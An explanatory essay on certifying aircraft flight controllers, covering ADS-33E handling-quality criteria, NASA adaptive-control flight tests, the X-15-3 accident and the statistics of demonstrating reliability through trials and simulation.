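The US Army's *Handling Qualities Requirements for Military Rotorcraft* (2000), known as ADS-33E, assesses a helicopter in two ways. Engineers measure how it responds to its controls and compare the results with numerical limits to get a predicted level. Test pilots then fly mission task elements, which are standard manoeuvres with stated tolerances, and their Cooper-Harper ratings give an assigned level. Ratings of 1 to 3 correspond to Level 1, ratings of 4 to 6 to Level 2, and worse ratings to Level 3, as long as the pilot can keep control. The helicopter's overall level combines the two assessments.

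The standard describes 23 task elements, including a hover, a slalom, a landing on a slope and an instrument approach. The buyer selects those that represent the helicopter's missions. Each element has a required level of agility, which determines the numerical limits that apply, so a helicopter that must manoeuvre aggressively has to meet stricter limits than one that only carries cargo between airfields.

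Under ADS-33E, a helicopter can't make up for a weakness in one area with strength in another. A predicted Level 1 requires meeting every criterion at Level 1, and an assigned Level 1 requires a Level 1 rating in every selected task. The standard warns that several Level 2 shortfalls can together produce Level 3 or worse.

The numerical criteria depend on the size of the movement. For large attitude changes, they set how far or how fast the helicopter must be able to rotate. For moderate changes, they use attitude quickness, the peak rotation rate divided by the change in attitude. For small corrections, they use bandwidth and phase delay.

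Bandwidth describes the loop that the pilot closes around the aircraft and its controller. For a stick that commands a rotation rate, it is the highest frequency at which a pilot can correct errors by moving the stick in proportion to them and still have a phase margin of 45 degrees and a gain margin of 6 dB. Suppose an aircraft's roll rate follows the stick with a time constant of 0.25 seconds, after a delay of 0.1 seconds. The bank angle then lags the stick by 135 degrees at 2.4 rad/s, which leaves a phase margin of 45 degrees. The gain requirement would allow 3.8 rad/s, so the bandwidth is the lower figure, 2.4 rad/s. Another 0.1 seconds of delay reduces the bandwidth to 1.8 rad/s and doubles the phase delay, which measures how steeply the lag grows at higher frequencies, from 0.07 to 0.14 seconds.

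A pilot who works harder to control the slower-responding aircraft soon reaches frequencies at which each correction adds to the motion, causing a pilot-induced oscillation. The controller's delay margin may not reflect this risk. If the extra delay lies between the stick and the controller, it is outside the controller's feedback loop, so the delay margin stays the same while the pilot's bandwidth falls by a quarter.

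### How engineers fit the limits to pilots' ratings

To decide how much bandwidth is enough, engineers use variable-stability aircraft, whose computers can make them respond like many different aircraft. Baillie and Morgan, of Canada's National Research Council, used a variable-stability Bell 205 helicopter to vary control bandwidth, sensitivity to the stick and the ability to reject disturbances, first in roll with the other axes held constant and then in pitch. Pilots rated and commented on each version. With enough such flights, engineers can plot each version by its measured values, mark it with its ratings, and draw a boundary between Level 1 and Level 2.

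A boundary drawn through one set of pilot ratings will agree with those ratings, so it needs to be tested on an aircraft that wasn't used to draw it. Mobility Engineering's *Evaluation of Aeronautical Design Standard* describes a flight test of the UH-60A Black Hawk that was meant to correlate the quantitative results with the pilots' evaluations and to check whether an earlier edition of the standard suited utility helicopters. Höfinger, Blanken and Strecker used a German Army CH-53G to examine whether the requirements for cargo helicopters were applicable and repeatable. Repeatability matters because disagreement between ratings limits how well any criterion can predict them, and no measurement can match both ratings if two pilots disagree by a whole level about the same helicopter.

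A criterion's success rate can be misleading by itself. Suppose that 20 of 100 aircraft are prone to pilot-induced oscillation. A criterion that catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 16 of the other 80 is right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a rule that declares every aircraft safe. A certifier therefore needs to know separately how many dangerous aircraft the criterion misses and how many safe ones it rejects.

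Adaptive control makes the predicted assessment in particular less reliable. Engineers usually measure bandwidth by moving the stick back and forth at increasing frequency, but an adaptive controller learns during this sweep. Its parameters at the end may differ from those at the start and from those it will have during a landing. If the engineers freeze the parameters for the measurement, they measure a different controller from the one the pilot will fly. The assigned assessment avoids this problem because the pilot flies the task while the controller adapts.

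### Tracking error and pilots' ratings on an F/A-18

NASA collected both kinds of evidence with a modified F/A-18 fighter. Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, compared three adaptive controllers, each added to the same non-adaptive controller:

- The simple controller had, in effect, one learned parameter for pitch and one for roll.
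- The normalised controller used the same parameters but learned more slowly during fast motion, and had an extra term to damp its learning.
- The disturbance-estimating controller also learned an estimate of outside disturbances in each axis.

The engineers simulated damage by changing the aerodynamic tables in the flight computer. One failure removed 80 per cent of the aircraft's pitch damping, its natural resistance to pitching motion. The other removed 117 per cent of the roll damping, so that a roll tended to speed up by itself. The pilots flew two tasks behind another aircraft at about 25,000 feet. In a 2 g turn, they had to bring the lead aircraft into the gunsight and then keep the central dot on it. In level flight, they had to move sideways until a mark on the display lined up with the lead aircraft's wingtip, and then hold it there. Holding it there for 80 per cent of the time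 counted as desired performance, and 50 per cent counted as adequate.

Hanson and colleagues measured performance by integrating the absolute difference between the reference model and the aircraft, a close relative of the accumulated tracking error M5. The agreement with the pilots was mixed:

| Condition and phase of task | Controller | Tracking error | Rating | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
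| No failure, acquiring the target | Disturbance-estimating | Slightly worse than without adaptation | 5, compared with Level 1 without adaptation | No |
| Reduced pitch damping, acquiring the target | All three | Much better than without adaptation | Better from both pilots | Yes |
| Reduced pitch damping, fine tracking | Normalised, Pilot A | As good as on the healthy aircraft | 5, compared with 2 on the healthy aircraft | No |
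| Reduced roll damping, acquiring the wingtip | Normalised, Pilot A | Most improved of all | Worst of the adaptive controllers | No |
| Reduced roll damping, fine tracking | Disturbance-estimating | Most improved | Best | Yes |

The paper discusses these cases in the most detail, so two agreements out of five isn't a success rate. The disagreements are informative because the flight recordings show why they happened.

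On the healthy aircraft, the disturbance-estimating controller had no disturbance to cancel. Its estimate responded to the pilot's commands instead, so the aircraft's pitch response kept changing. Pilot A reported about two overshoots each time he acquired the target, and had to ease off and let the motion die away. The changing response barely affected the tracking error because that metric measures distance from the reference model, not how predictable the response feels.

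A pitch-tracking score couldn't reveal the problem Pilot A noticed in the 2 g turn with reduced pitch damping, because the problem was in roll. The normalised controller restored the pitch response, but Pilot A used the stick and rudder against each other, which left a steady roll error. The controller adapted as if the aircraft had changed, which made the roll axis less stable. The roll parameters were smaller and steadier for Pilot B, who seldom used the rudder.

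A more serious discrepancy occurred in the wingtip task with reduced roll damping. On Pilot A's first attempt at fine tracking with the normalised controller, the aircraft oscillated severely in roll. The pilot repeated the task, and the published rating and tracking error come from the second attempt. Hanson and colleagues suggest that the oscillation may have made him fly more gently. His roll commands were 20 to 50 per cent larger with the other two controllers, so the normalised controller's low error while acquiring the wingtip reflects an easier test. A certifier who received only the table of scores would rank this controller highest for the manoeuvre and would not know about the oscillation.

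The cause was again a steady roll error, this time from the leader's wingtip vortex. A simplified version of the learning rule shows how a constant error b can corrupt the roll parameter θ. Here p is the roll rate and N sets the strength of the normalisation:

dθ/dt = Γbp / (1 + Np²)

Without normalisation, N is zero, and the total change in θ is Γb times the change in bank angle. When the aircraft rolls right and then back to level, the changes cancel. With normalisation, a fast roll changes θ less than a slow one through the same angle. If N is 0.01 and p is in degrees per second, rolling 30 degrees to the right in one second changes θ by 3Γb, but returning to level over six seconds changes it by 24Γb in the other direction. θ ends up far from its starting value although the aircraft is level again. This may explain why the simple controller showed no comparable problem. In the actual flight,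 θ reached the correct size but with the wrong sign, which doubled the effect of the damage instead of cancelling it.

The engineers had added the normalisation and damping because the simple controller sometimes learned too much and became unstable in the piloted simulator, especially when the pilot made rapid commands or the failure didn't match the controller's parameters. They had then tuned all three controllers in the simulator to adapt as fast as possible without visible side effects. In these flights, the normalised controller oscillated and the simple one had no significant side effects, which shows that fixing a problem seen in simulation can cause a different problem in flight. The flights don't rule out the instability seen in the simulator, because both failures were of the kind that the simple controller's parameters could match.

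Pilots' comments led the NASA team to look for other measures. *Complexity and Pilot Workload Metrics for the Evaluation of Adaptive Flight Controls* (Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, 2014) adapted existing measures of aggressiveness and duty cycle, which describe how hard the pilot works the stick and how much of the time. These measures can distinguish a pilot who holds the wingtip easily from one who holds it equally well with constant corrections. Like the tracking error in the table, they come from the flight, so they help explain a rating but can't predict one before anyone flies.

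Hanson and colleagues also proposed a measure of the controller's complexity and a scale for annoying side effects. Their earlier paper identified three sources of complexity: mathematical elements that need special protection, such as integrators and divisions; constants that the designer must tune; and the number of inputs and outputs. A simpler controller should be cheaper to verify. But complexity did not predict success in the F/A-18 flights. The most complex controller got some of the best ratings on the damaged aircraft and the worst on the healthy one, and the controller of middle complexity had the severe oscillation.

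An earlier NASA programme had similar problems with a learned controller. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe a neural network on the NF-15B research aircraft that adjusted the control gains in flight based on the measured response, and Nguyen lists pilot-induced oscillations among the programme's difficulties.

### Delay margins and ratings on a small transport

Designers set the L1 adaptive controller's stability margins before it flew in NASA's AirSTAR programme, so the margins can be compared with the outcome. AirSTAR flew a jet-powered model of a transport aircraft at 5.5 per cent of full size, with a research pilot in a ground cockpit. *L1 Adaptive Flight Control System* (Xargay, Hovakimyan and colleagues) reports that the controller had a delay margin of at least 0.1 seconds and a gain margin of at least 6 dB, and kept the same filters throughout.

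The pilot first flew it in a simulator. The task was to raise the nose until the wing met the air at an angle of 8 degrees, within one second, and hold that angle for two seconds. One degree of error was desired performance and two degrees was adequate. The engineers progressively removed the aircraft's static stability, its tendency to return to its original angle by itself, and compared L1 with a conventional fixed controller:

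| Static stability removed | L1 controller | Conventional controller |
|---|---|---|
| None | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| 50% | Level 1 | 4 |
| 75% | Level 1 | 5 |
| 100% | 4 | Level 3, close to uncontrollable |

The two controllers were equally good on the undamaged aircraft, so testing only that aircraft would not have predicted which one could cope with damage. The L1 rating also gave little warning as the aircraft lost three-quarters of its stability. Xargay and colleagues call these results preliminary because the pilot had no training on the tasks and didn't repeat them.

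Flights in 2010 used a harder task, in which the pilot started to one side of an imaginary runway at a safe altitude and had to line up and descend into a target box. The slides by Hovakimyan compare L1 with direct control, in which the stick moves the control surfaces without any feedback:

| Aircraft | Direct control | L1 controller |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 4 | 3 |
| Neutral stability | 10, uncontrollable | 5 |
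| Unstable | Not rated | 7 |

The L1 design had a delay margin of 0.147 seconds in these flights, yet its three ratings ranged from satisfactory to unacceptable. The margin measures tolerance to delay at the design condition and gives little indication of how well the controller will recover performance on a damaged aircraft. The pilot stopped another test on the unstable aircraft. The controller recovered as soon as the engineer switched off the simulated damage, and within ten seconds the pilot was making an aggressive turn. Hovakimyan proposed giving up some of the delay margin to get better performance. A larger margin would then go with a worse rating, the opposite of what a certifier would want from a proxy.

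The rating of 5 at neutral stability might still be acceptable. ADS-33E allows a helicopter's handling to degrade after a failure if the failure is rare enough, and lets the government specify the minimum level for particular failures. Under rules like these, L1's benefit would be reaching Level 2 where direct control was impossible.

Hovakimyan developed the method, so NASA's comparison of it with other designs is more independent evidence. In *A Piloted Evaluation of Damage Accommodating Flight Control*, Cunningham, Cox and colleagues tested nine control laws on the same model aircraft over eight flights. The laws included three types of adaptive control, several linear designs and direct control. In one test, the pilot flew a figure of eight while the computer added delay in steps of 0.005 seconds, until the aircraft developed a growing oscillation or the delay reached 0.2 seconds. In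 the other, the pilot flew the landing task with normal, neutral and unstable versions of the aircraft.

The adaptive controllers gave the greatest overall benefit in the landing ratings, and all the controllers did much better than direct control. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a controller that tolerates a long delay may still perform inadequately after a failure, so it would have been unsafe to choose among the nine controllers by delay tolerance alone.

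The delay test can slightly overstate the margin, as a short simulation can, because the computer held each step for only five seconds and oscillations just past the limit grow slowly.

A task, like a metric, can fail to reveal differences between controllers. Cunningham and colleagues also tried jamming one side of the elevator, which halved the pilot's pitch authority and made the aircraft roll when the pilot pitched. They dropped this case because every feedback controller handled the fault so well that the pilot couldn't tell it had happened. For a certifier, this is good evidence that all of the feedback controllers tolerate that fault, but it doesn't show that they would do equally well under harder conditions.

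All the ratings came from one pilot, who generally flew each case once. Cunningham and colleagues describe the study as an initial screening. It provides stronger evidence that feedback beats direct control here than it does for any ranking of the adaptive designs.

### Tasks without a pilot

A Cooper-Harper rating combines the result of a task with the pilot's effort. When a computer flies the aircraft, engineers can keep the task and its tolerances, but there is no pilot to report effort. In the AirSTAR landing task, desired performance required the wings to be within 10 degrees of level and the aircraft to enter a box 164 feet long and 12 feet wide. Judged only by these limits, an automatic controller that meets them easily gets the same result as one that would fail with slightly more wind.

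Engineers can recover some of the missing information by making the task harder in steps, for example with more wind, delay or damage, and recording how much the controller tolerates before it misses the box. Measuring how a temporal-logic score changes with delay uses the same idea. They can also record how much of the actuators' travel the controller uses, which partly replaces the pilot's report of how hard the task was to fly. Neither measurement replaces a comment such as Pilot A's remark about the overshoots, which led the F/A-18 engineers to look at the learned parameters.

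The tolerances also need to suit the size of the aircraft. Small aircraft move faster relative to their size, so engineers use dynamic scaling. If lengths shrink by a factor n, speeds and times shrink by √n, while angles and accelerations stay the same. At 5.5 per cent of full size, the factor for time is √0.055, or 0.235, so the model responds 4.26 times as fast as the full-size aircraft. The landing task then translates as follows:

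| Quantity | On the model | Full-size equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 15 s | 64 s |
| Average speed | 71 knots | 303 knots |
| Desired width of the box | 12 feet | 218 feet |
| Bank-angle limit | 10° | 10° |
| L1 design delay margin | 0.147 s | 0.63 s |

A full-size airliner approaches a runway at roughly half that speed, and 218 feet is wider than most of the runways it uses. A rating of 3 on the model is therefore not evidence that a full-size airliner would get a 3 in a real landing. Cunningham and colleagues intended their ratings only for comparing controllers, and the scaling supports that restriction.

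If an uncrewed aircraft's mission is to land on a particular pad, the tolerance should be based on the pad rather than on a scaled-down helicopter standard. Scaling is more useful for limits on the quality of motion. For example, ADS-33E requires a helicopter with heading hold to return to its heading within 10 seconds of a disturbance. The equivalent for an aircraft a sixteenth of the size is 2.5 seconds. However, the weather doesn't scale with the aircraft, so a scaled-down manoeuvre flown in the same wind is a much harder test. A 10-knot gust affects the small aircraft as a 40-knot gust would affect the large one.

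### Scores from recordings and simulators

Developers of driving and robot software often score a network on recordings, because they can't run a road test for every version. They show the network what a human driver saw and measure how much its steering differs from the human's. This offline score is easy to compute and repeatable, but the network's mistakes don't affect its next input.

A small example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Let y be a car's distance from the centre of its lane in metres, and let a crosswind push it sideways at 0.05 metres per second:

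dy/dt = u + 0.05

The human driver steers with u = −y and, in the recordings, stays within 0.1 metres of the centre, with every position in that range equally common. One network has learned this rule, but its output is always wrong by 0.1 metres per second, in a random direction chosen ten times a second. A second network has learned nothing and always steers straight ahead (u = 0). On the recordings, the second network's average error is 0.05 metres per second, half that of the first. On the road, however, the second network drifts steadily and is a metre from the centre after 20 seconds, while the first, starting from the centre, never strays more than 0.15 metres.

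The recordings favour the wrong network because they contain almost no examples of a car already a metre off course, where the difference between the networks matters most. A good driver seldom needs such a large correction. The imitation policy of Gahlawat and colleagues, which needed an L1 controller to keep it stable, had the same weakness.

A closed-loop simulator avoids this error because each command changes what happens next. The AirSTAR programme gives a limited comparison between simulator and flight. In the simulator, the L1 controller held the aircraft at angles of 14, 20 and 26 degrees to the airflow, beyond the stall. In flight, the pilot twice reached 18 degrees with L1 and described the aircraft as controllable, while all three attempts with direct control failed. The controllers therefore ranked the same in flight as in the simulator. The ratings at neutral stability were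 also close, at 4 in the simulator and 5 in flight, although the flight task was different and the aircraft had also lost its roll damping.

The simulator was less reliable at predicting absolute levels. Xargay and colleagues treated the undamaged aircraft with direct control as Level 1, but in the landing task it was rated 4, which is Level 2, probably because the task demanded more precision than ordinary flying. A prediction of "Level 1" means little unless the task is specified.

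Even a high correlation between simulated and real results may not help a certifier. Suppose five controllers succeed in 10, 20, 90, 92 and 94 per cent of simulated runs, and in 5, 15, 90, 88 and 86 per cent of real ones. The correlation is 0.998, but nearly all of it comes from the gap between the two bad controllers and the three good ones. The simulator ranks the three good ones, which are the only ones a manufacturer might submit, in reverse order of their real success. A correlation is useful for certification only if it holds among controllers good enough to be submitted.

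### How a proxy stops tracking the task

A criterion that worked well on one kind of vehicle may fail on a new kind. ADS-33E applies to land-based helicopters and says that operation from small ships in rough seas may need additional or different requirements. NASA met this problem when it flew the F/A-18 with part of the roll command also commanding pitch. Fixed-wing aircraft had no accepted limit for such coupling, so the engineers compared the pilots' ratings with two considerably different limits, one from helicopters and a proposed one from an F-16. One pilot's ratings were closer to the helicopter limit and another's to the F-16 limit, so the flights didn't show which limit was right.

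A metric can also predict success under most conditions but not when the controller is close to failing. Tracking error has this problem when an adaptive controller compensates for a weakening actuator, which keeps the error low and hides the fault. If engineers test only mild faults, they will find that low tracking error goes with successful tasks and conclude that the metric predicts success. They also need tests in which the controller fails, because only those show whether the metric changes before or after the failure.

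Optimisation makes both problems worse. In the pitch-rate example, raising the adaptation gain Γ reduces the largest error on the designer's model. Suppose the real aircraft has a 0.05-second delay that the model omits. As Γ rises from 1 to 10, the error on the model falls and the real aircraft also improves. But the real loop becomes unstable when Γ passes about 39, and a designer who keeps minimising the error will go past that point. The metric is a fair guide among ordinary designs, but relying on it leads the designer to gains where it no longer is.

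Selection has a similar effect even when nobody tunes anything. Suppose a metric equals a controller's true quality plus a random error that varies just as much. If a manufacturer builds 100 controllers and submits the one with the best score, its score will average 3.5 units above the mean, but its true quality will average only 1.8 units above, where one unit is the standard deviation of true quality. The difference is random error, which a fresh test will not reproduce. The same thing can happen when a designer tries 100 settings of one controller.

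The F/A-18 team's tuning method is a practical example of this risk. The team sped up learning until side effects such as overworked actuators appeared in the simulator, then stopped. This leaves little margin for side effects that the simulator doesn't show, such as a controller learning from another aircraft's wake.

A certifier can reduce the problem by treating margins as minimum requirements instead of quantities to maximise, and by withholding some tests from the designer until the design is fixed. The two assessments in ADS-33E provide a comparable safeguard. A manufacturer can tune a helicopter to meet every numerical limit, but pilots who had no part in the tuning can still rate it Level 2. An uncrewed aircraft needs an equivalent check, using task elements or flight conditions that the designer did not use for tuning.

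## How many trials would it take to demonstrate competence directly?

A certifier who distrusts proxy metrics can ask the manufacturer to fly the mission many times and count the failures. NASA gathered this kind of evidence on an aircraft that flew 64 times with an adaptive controller and broke up on the 65th flight.

### The last flight of the X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that a B-52 bomber dropped at 45,000 feet. It climbed as high as 354,200 feet and glided to a landing about 12 minutes after release. Two of the three X-15s had fixed-gain controllers. The third, the X-15-3, had the MH-96, an adaptive controller from Honeywell that first flew in December 1961.

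According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the controller raised the gain in each axis until the loop began a small oscillation on the verge of instability, and lowered the gain when the oscillation exceeded a preset size. In thin air, where the control surfaces have little effect, the gain rose to its maximum. In denser air it was supposed to fall. Thompson and Welsh write in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that the designers wanted almost no gain margin in the actuator loop, so that the gain would always be as high as possible. The usual requirement of a 6 dB gain margin would have ruled this out. Yet pilots rated the aircraft about as highly as the other two X-15s in most phases of flight, and preferred it outside the atmosphere and during re-entry.

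The accident happened on 15 November 1967. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give a timed sequence, shown here in minutes and seconds after launch:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | An experiment's electric motor starts arcing and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
| 1:33 | The pilot, Michael Adams, begins a planned rocking of the wings, overshoots the planned angles, and the nose starts drifting to the right |
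| 2:44 | The aircraft passes its peak altitude |
| 2:58 | Adams switches to direct control of the small rockets that turn the aircraft in thin air |
| 3:46 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 3:54 | Adams reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive |
| 4:30 | The adaptive controller starts driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate |
| 4:47 | The aircraft begins to break up |

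During the climb, the electrical noise included frequencies that the adaptive controller monitored for oscillation. Thompson and Welsh report that this noise repeatedly drove the gains too low and delayed their recovery. In the dive, the gain was too high. NASA explains that large, slow signals could saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation that should have lowered the gain. The gain then rose past its critical value, and the oscillation grew until the actuators reached their maximum rate and it became self-sustaining. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so saturation in one axis could leave no control in the other.

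The sources differ on what destroyed the aircraft. NASA says the loss of damping let the motions left over from the spin continue until they overloaded the structure. Barshi and colleagues blame loads produced by the oscillating control surfaces. In both accounts, the adaptive controller prevented a recovery after the spin, but it was not the only cause of the accident. Barshi and colleagues also blame the untested experiment, a display with two easily confused modes, and ground controllers who did not abort the flight. They think Adams would probably have prevented the final oscillation if he had switched off the adaptive controller when he took direct control. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise traces the loss to electrical, control and instrument failures that also affected the pilot's decisions.

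NASA's engineers knew early in development that the actuators could not follow large commands at high gain, and NASA counts two flights on which saturation briefly made the aircraft uncontrollable in roll. Such a flight would still count as a success in a tally of completed missions. The gain also strayed from its critical value on every flight, usually without consequence, which made the deviation look harmless. The earlier flights had not tested the condition that started the accident, because the experiment that arced had never before operated at high altitude.

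In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call the X-15 accident the only one fatal to the crew of an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. That record offers limited reassurance because so few crewed vehicles have flown with such a system.

### A simulated rerun

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the flight in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* to test whether the aircraft would have survived with a modern adaptive controller. They modelled the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. With a reconstructed MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading and entered a spin, and its adaptive system began to oscillate.

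Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with fixed gains designed for ten points along the planned trajectory, plus an adaptive correction with a stability proof. This controller completed the flight after the same fault, although the control surfaces were at or near their limits for significant periods. They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with such a controller.

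One simulated fault cannot support that conclusion, and the simulated fault differs from the recorded one. Thompson and Welsh found that the disturbance affected the flight controls mainly by changing the gains. Dydek and colleagues write that no recorded data from the crash were available, but Thompson and Welsh had already published a time history of the flight. The simulation also did not reproduce the recovery from the spin, so its oscillation began during the spin, while the real one began after it.

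*Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (Dydek, 2007) describes the model in more detail. The model limits how far the control surfaces can move, but the paper mentions no limit on how fast they can move, although the real oscillation sustained itself at the actuators' maximum rate. A later version of the work, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), also designs for saturation in magnitude. The new controller therefore passed a test that left out the actuators' rate limit, which was central to the accident.

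The rerun doesn't show how much of the improvement came from adaptation either, because it includes no run with the new fixed gains alone. Dydek's thesis compares fixed-gain and adaptive versions at a single flight condition, where the adaptive version tolerated a much greater loss of control effectiveness.

### Trials without a failure

Suppose that each mission fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n missions all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough successes in a row that a system with a failure rate of p would have produced them at most 5 per cent of the time:

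(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p)

When p is small, showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below p takes about 3/p trials without a failure. Any failure raises the number of trials needed. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials with no failures, or about 4,740 with one.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 missions | 29 |
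| 1 in 100 missions | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 missions | 2,995 |
| 1 in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours |

The X-15-3's 64 flights before the accident ruled out only a loss rate above 4.6 per cent, or about 1 in 22, so the controller could still have been far more dangerous than any a certifier would approve. NASA's reliability models predicted 100,000 hours between functional failures of the system's electronics, but all 65 flights together lasted about 13 hours, too short a time to check that prediction. The prediction also concerned component failures, whereas in the final dive the adaptation rule itself was unsuited to the conditions.

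To have a good chance of passing, a manufacturer also needs a controller much more reliable than required. One that fails once in 2,000 missions fails half as often as the 1-in-1,000 requirement allows, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 missions without a failure. For a 90 per cent chance, it must fail no more than about once in 28,000 missions.

Airliner designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure of a flight-critical system in a billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to demonstrate this. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that no statistical method avoids the problem. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers correct mistakes, also need excessive testing.

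Butler and Finelli extend the argument to fault-tolerant software, which runs separately written versions of a program in the hope that they won't fail together. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours. If 1 per cent of the failures are common to both, the rate rises to once in ten million hours. An engineer would again need an enormous number of hours of testing to rule out such rare joint failures.

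Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* similarly finds that the levels of reliability one can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for systems at the standard's most demanding safety level, while another part recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

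### When the trials stop counting

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that their conditions match real use, and that the system stays the same. The first two assumptions are hard to meet for any machine. If trials come in batches of ten that share the same weather and always succeed or fail together, 2,995 successes are equivalent to only about 299 independent ones, which is enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 but not 1 in 1,000.

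A test can be just as misleading if its mix of conditions is unrepresentative. Suppose a delivery drone flies 10 per cent of its missions at dusk, but only 30 of its 2,995 test flights take place then. Thirty successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 9.5 per cent at dusk. Dusk flights alone could then cause nearly 1 failure in 100 missions overall, ten times the rate the test seemed to rule out.

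Learning violates the third assumption. If engineers retrain a network between versions, the old version's successes don't establish the new version's competence. A fleet that completes 100 missions a day needs 30 days to collect 2,995 trials, so with monthly updates each version would finish its demonstration just as the next replaced it. Engineers could carry over some evidence if they proved that an update changed the controller's commands only slightly, but they would need a separate argument that slightly different commands could not cause new failures.

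An adaptive controller changes as it learns, even if nobody updates its software. If it resets its learned parameters before each mission, a tester can treat the learning rule as the fixed system and sample its whole behaviour, including the learning. If it keeps what it has learned, the controller being tested on the thousandth mission is different from the one tested on the first.

For example, suppose the learned parameters drift, so that the chance of failure is one in a million on a vehicle's first mission and rises by one in a million with each mission after that. A manufacturer tests 100 vehicles for 30 missions each. The test has a 95 per cent chance of finishing without a failure, and its 3,000 successes seem to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. But each vehicle exceeds that rate after 1,000 missions in service, and by mission 3,000 its chance of failure is 3 in 1,000. To detect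 the drift, the manufacturer needs to test vehicles that have been learning for as long as those in service, rather than more new ones.

Two vehicles that have completed the same number of missions may also have learned different things, as the controller on NASA's F/A-18 did with different pilots. A representative test therefore has to sample learning histories as well as weather and tasks.

### Looking for rare failures in simulation

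Simulated missions are much cheaper than real ones, but most of the computing time can still be wasted on missions that succeed. Suppose an autopilot fails only when a gust from the left exceeds 4.75 standard deviations. If gusts are normally distributed, this happens about once in a million missions. Estimating that rate with a standard error of 10 per cent takes about 100 million runs of ordinary random simulation.

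Importance sampling generates dangerous conditions more often than they really occur and corrects for this afterwards. If f(x) is the real probability density of a gust of strength x, and g(x) is the density used in the simulation, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) × the sum of f(x)/g(x) over the runs that fail

If the engineer centres the simulated gusts on 4.75 standard deviations, about half the runs fail, and each failure counts as at most 1/80,000 of a failure. About 540 runs then give the same accuracy as the 100 million.

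This works only if the engineer knows where the failures are. If an equally strong gust from the right also makes the autopilot fail, the true failure rate is twice as high, but the shifted simulation will almost never generate such a gust. The estimate will still be one in a million, with a small apparent error. It also depends on how accurately the engineer has described extreme weather. If real gusts vary by 10 per cent more than the model assumes, gusts from the left alone cause failures at nearly eight times the estimated rate.

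Adaptive stress testing searches for failures instead of assuming where they are. A search program, often trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the disturbances at each step of a simulated mission. It earns points for causing a failure and loses points for using unlikely disturbances. Suppose an aircraft crashes after either one gust of 6 standard deviations or three consecutive gusts of 2.5. Under a normal distribution, the three moderate gusts are about 5,600 times more likely than the single extreme gust with calm on either side, so the search favours them.

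The result is a plausible way for the system to fail, which engineers can study and correct, but not a failure rate. The program can also combine only the disturbances in the simulator. Such a search might have found the X-15's saturation problem, because NASA's simulator already reproduced the actuator limits. It could not have found the arcing experiment's effect unless someone had modelled electrical noise reaching the flight controls, and Thompson and Welsh note that the adaptive system was supposedly isolated from it.

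### Stopping early and correcting the simulator

When failures are fairly common, a tester may need fewer real trials if they decide after each one whether to continue. The standard method is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Suppose a robot is acceptable if it fails 1 per cent of its tasks and unacceptable if it fails 5 per cent, and the tester tolerates a 5 per cent chance of wrongly accepting a robot and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting one. The score starts at zero. Each failure adds ln(0.05/0.01) = 1.61, and each success adds ln(0.95/0.99) = −0.041. The tester rejects the robot if the score rises to 2.94 and accepts it if the score falls to −2.94.

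A robot with no failures passes after 72 trials, and one that fails twice in its first eight trials is rejected. On average, the test takes about 110 trials for the acceptable robot and 80 for the unacceptable one. A fixed-size test with the same protection against wrong decisions needs 181. An unlucky sequence can take more than 181 trials, so the test is shorter only on average.

The tester must set these limits in advance. With an ordinary zero-failure test, a developer might be tempted to start again after each failure. A robot that fails 5 per cent of its tasks has a 5 per cent chance of completing the required 59 trials without a failure, but if it can attempt the test ten times, its chance of passing at least once is 39 per cent. Developers of learned controllers can easily justify a restart, because they can retrain after each failure and call the result a new version. Unless the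 retraining changes something important, the restart only gives the same robot another chance to pass.

Sequential testing saves little when the permitted failure rate is very low. If the same test has to distinguish 1 failure in 10,000 missions from 1 in 1,000, even a perfect controller needs 3,270 successes to pass.

Another way to save real trials is to use them to measure the simulator's error. The tester runs many simulated trials and repeats a few of them on the real robot under matching conditions. The estimated success rate is

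simulated success rate + average of (real result − simulated result) over the matched pairs

where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Suppose that a robot's learned controller succeeds in 80 per cent of 10,000 simulated attempts to pick up an object. In 100 matched pairs, it succeeds 82 times in simulation and 74 times in reality. The corrected estimate is 80 − 8 = 72 per cent.

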